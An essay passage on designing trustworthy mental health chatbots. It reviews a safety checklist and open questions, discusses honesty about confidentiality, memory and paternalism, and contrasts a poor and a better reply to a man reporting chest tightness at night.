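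*A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) turns recommendations from 43 papers into yes-or-no items covering openness about training data, clear limits, privacy, emergencies, inclusive design and user control. The researchers tried the checklist on Woebot and found that the app met several of the principles, but some important information was buried deep in its website.

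The checklist is useful for spotting omissions, but nobody has tested whether a chatbot that passes it keeps people safer. Haran and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the items does not guarantee good results, and that yes-or-no answers are too crude for judging qualities such as empathy. Some items may make users' trust less well calibrated. The checklist recommends building rapport, imitating the pauses of natural conversation and using a human-like tone to encourage trust. If the experiments on warmth are right, these features could make wrong answers more persuasive.

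| Safeguard | What researchers have done | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about professional limits | Zhang and colleagues tested it with an imaginary chatbot | Whether it changes what people do in a crisis |
| Filters and risk classifiers | Developers built them into several of the 21 chatbots | How many crises most of them miss |
| Clinicians supervising every reply | Therabot's clinicians stepped in 13 times | How to provide similar protection for millions of users |
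| Referral to crisis services | Several developers included it | How often users of these chatbots reach help |
| User control over stored data | Yoo and colleagues recommend it, and two of the 21 studies reported rights to see and delete data | Whether users understand and use these controls |
| Rapport and a human-like tone | Haran and colleagues recommend them | Whether users can still reject wrong advice |

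### Which preferences to meet

Most preferences about how a chatbot helps, such as its voice or the length of its replies, are easy to respect because a poor choice usually does little damage. Designers should examine a preference more carefully if meeting it would require the chatbot to say something false or fail to mention a danger.

A chatbot that always agrees with users fails them when they are wrong about something important. If a student writes that nobody would miss him, the chatbot can acknowledge that he feels alone, but it should briefly disagree, give a reason and ask about his safety. Sun and Wang similarly recommend that chatbots keep a consistent position on critical information.

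A promise of complete confidentiality is also false if the company may review the conversation. An honest company could explain the exceptions or change its practice to make the promise true. One proposal in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review would store data on the user's device, where only the user could see it. But users should know that no reviewer could then notice a crisis and the company could not send an alert.

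Memory is harder to design for because both keeping and deleting information can cause harm. Participants in Yoo and colleagues' study wanted advice that fitted their lives but withheld the sensitive details the chatbot needed to give it. The researchers suggest showing users what the chatbot has stored and inferred about them. However, a user who deletes an old conversation about suicide may also delete a warning sign. If the company keeps a separate safety note, it should tell users that the note exists and whether they can delete it.

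A chatbot that remembers users may also lead them to trust it more than they should. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research showing that users who see a chatbot as personalised also tend to see it as warm and competent. But remembering personal details doesn't make a chatbot better at judging symptoms such as chest pain.

### Whether questioning preferences is paternalistic

A woman who has managed depression for twenty years may reasonably object to designers deciding which of her preferences count. She asked for a sympathetic listener, but the company gave her a chatbot that argues and keeps mentioning helplines. People often assume that those with mental illness cannot judge their own needs, and Purohit and Heuer themselves criticise paternalistic assumptions in AI design. If the chatbot annoys her enough, she may switch to one with no safeguards.

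The objection is valid for measures that take away a choice. When Clare R, one chatbot in the review, detected a safety concern, it directed the person to crisis services but also blocked further use of the app. Blocking the app could leave someone alone when they most need help.

It is a weaker argument against honesty and disagreement. A chatbot that tells her the limits of confidentiality, or says it thinks she is in danger, leaves her free to ignore it. She can also make a better choice with true information than with a comforting falsehood. A false promise of privacy would be more disrespectful, because it would lead her to disclose things she might otherwise have kept to herself.

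Users also ask for some of these limits, as Purohit and Heuer's participants did when they called for safeguards. Designers should still avoid repeating a warning in every reply. They can let users turn off routine reminders, provided the chatbot warns them again when it detects a new sign of serious danger.

### A tight chest at one in the morning

The requirements are easier to judge when applied to a single conversation. A man in Britain, alone at home at one in the morning, tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight for half an hour and that his wife, who is away, thinks it's indigestion. He asks whether he can take an antacid and go to bed.

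A poor reply might read:

> I'm so sorry you're feeling uncomfortable! Your wife could well be right, as indigestion often causes tightness in the chest. An antacid and an extra pillow may help. Other possible causes include muscle strain, anxiety and, less commonly, heart problems. I'm not a doctor, so please see a healthcare professional if your symptoms persist. Would you like some tips for sleeping with heartburn?

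A better reply would be:

> Call 999 now and tell them your chest feels tight. This could be a heart attack. Your wife may be right that it's indigestion, but the two can feel alike, and neither she nor I can tell which it is. I can't make the call for you. Don't drive yourself to hospital. Unlock the front door if you can, then sit down and wait. If something is stopping you from calling, tell me what it is.

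The poor reply fails because the man could read all of it and still go to bed. Most of it is true, and it would pass a test that checked only for a disclaimer and a referral.

**Risk detection.** The poor reply lists heart problems fourth among the possible causes, while the better one starts with what to do. Asking questions first is often sensible, but here no answer he could type would make it safe to wait. The person who takes his emergency call can ask the questions while help is on its way.

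**Respectful disagreement.** The poor reply repeats his wife's theory, which he also hopes to hear. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that this kind of reassurance could sway ChatGPT Health in borderline cases. The better reply takes her view seriously and explains why it isn't enough to act on. It doesn't call her foolish, since he may trust her more than he trusts a chatbot.

**Honesty about limits.** "I'm not a doctor" is true in every conversation, so it doesn't help the user decide anything in this one. It's better for the chatbot to say exactly what it can't judge, and that it can't call for help, in case the user is expecting an ambulance.

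**Routes to people.** "A healthcare professional" could mean an appointment next week. The better reply gives one number, which the app should turn into a button. The number must match the country he is in, and a chatbot in the Oxford trial got this wrong. The reply's last sentence gives him a reason to keep writing if he hesitates, so the chatbot can address what is stopping him, as a trained community helper would.

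**Memory.** If he has allowed the chatbot to remember that he takes blood pressure tablets, it can remind him to tell the ambulance crew. But if he asked about heartburn three times last month, the chatbot might wrongly assume that this is the same problem. His history can give the chatbot more reason to tell him to call, but it should never stop it from doing so.

**Privacy.** The better reply doesn't ask for his name, address or medical records. He will have to give his address on the phone, but the chatbot doesn't need it. This is also the wrong moment for a privacy notice, which he should have seen when he first used the app.

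The replies also differ in tone. The poor reply opens with sympathy and ends with an offer to keep chatting, which makes its bad advice pleasant to follow. The better reply is short and a little blunt, and it puts the most important instruction in the first sentence in case he reads no further.

To test this requirement, a company could send several hundred versions of his message through the app itself. Some would leave out the wife's opinion, some would include a history of heartburn, and others would mention the tight chest near the end of a long chat about something else. The first sentence of the chatbot's reply to each version should tell him to call the emergency services. The tests also need harmless complaints, such as sore legs after a run, because otherwise a chatbot that told everyone to call the emergency services would get a perfect score.

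The company would then have to test the replies on people. It could show volunteers the better reply and a dangerously reassuring one written in the same calm style, ask what they would do, and explain afterwards which was wrong. If nearly everyone would follow both, the chatbot's wording doesn't protect users when its advice is wrong.
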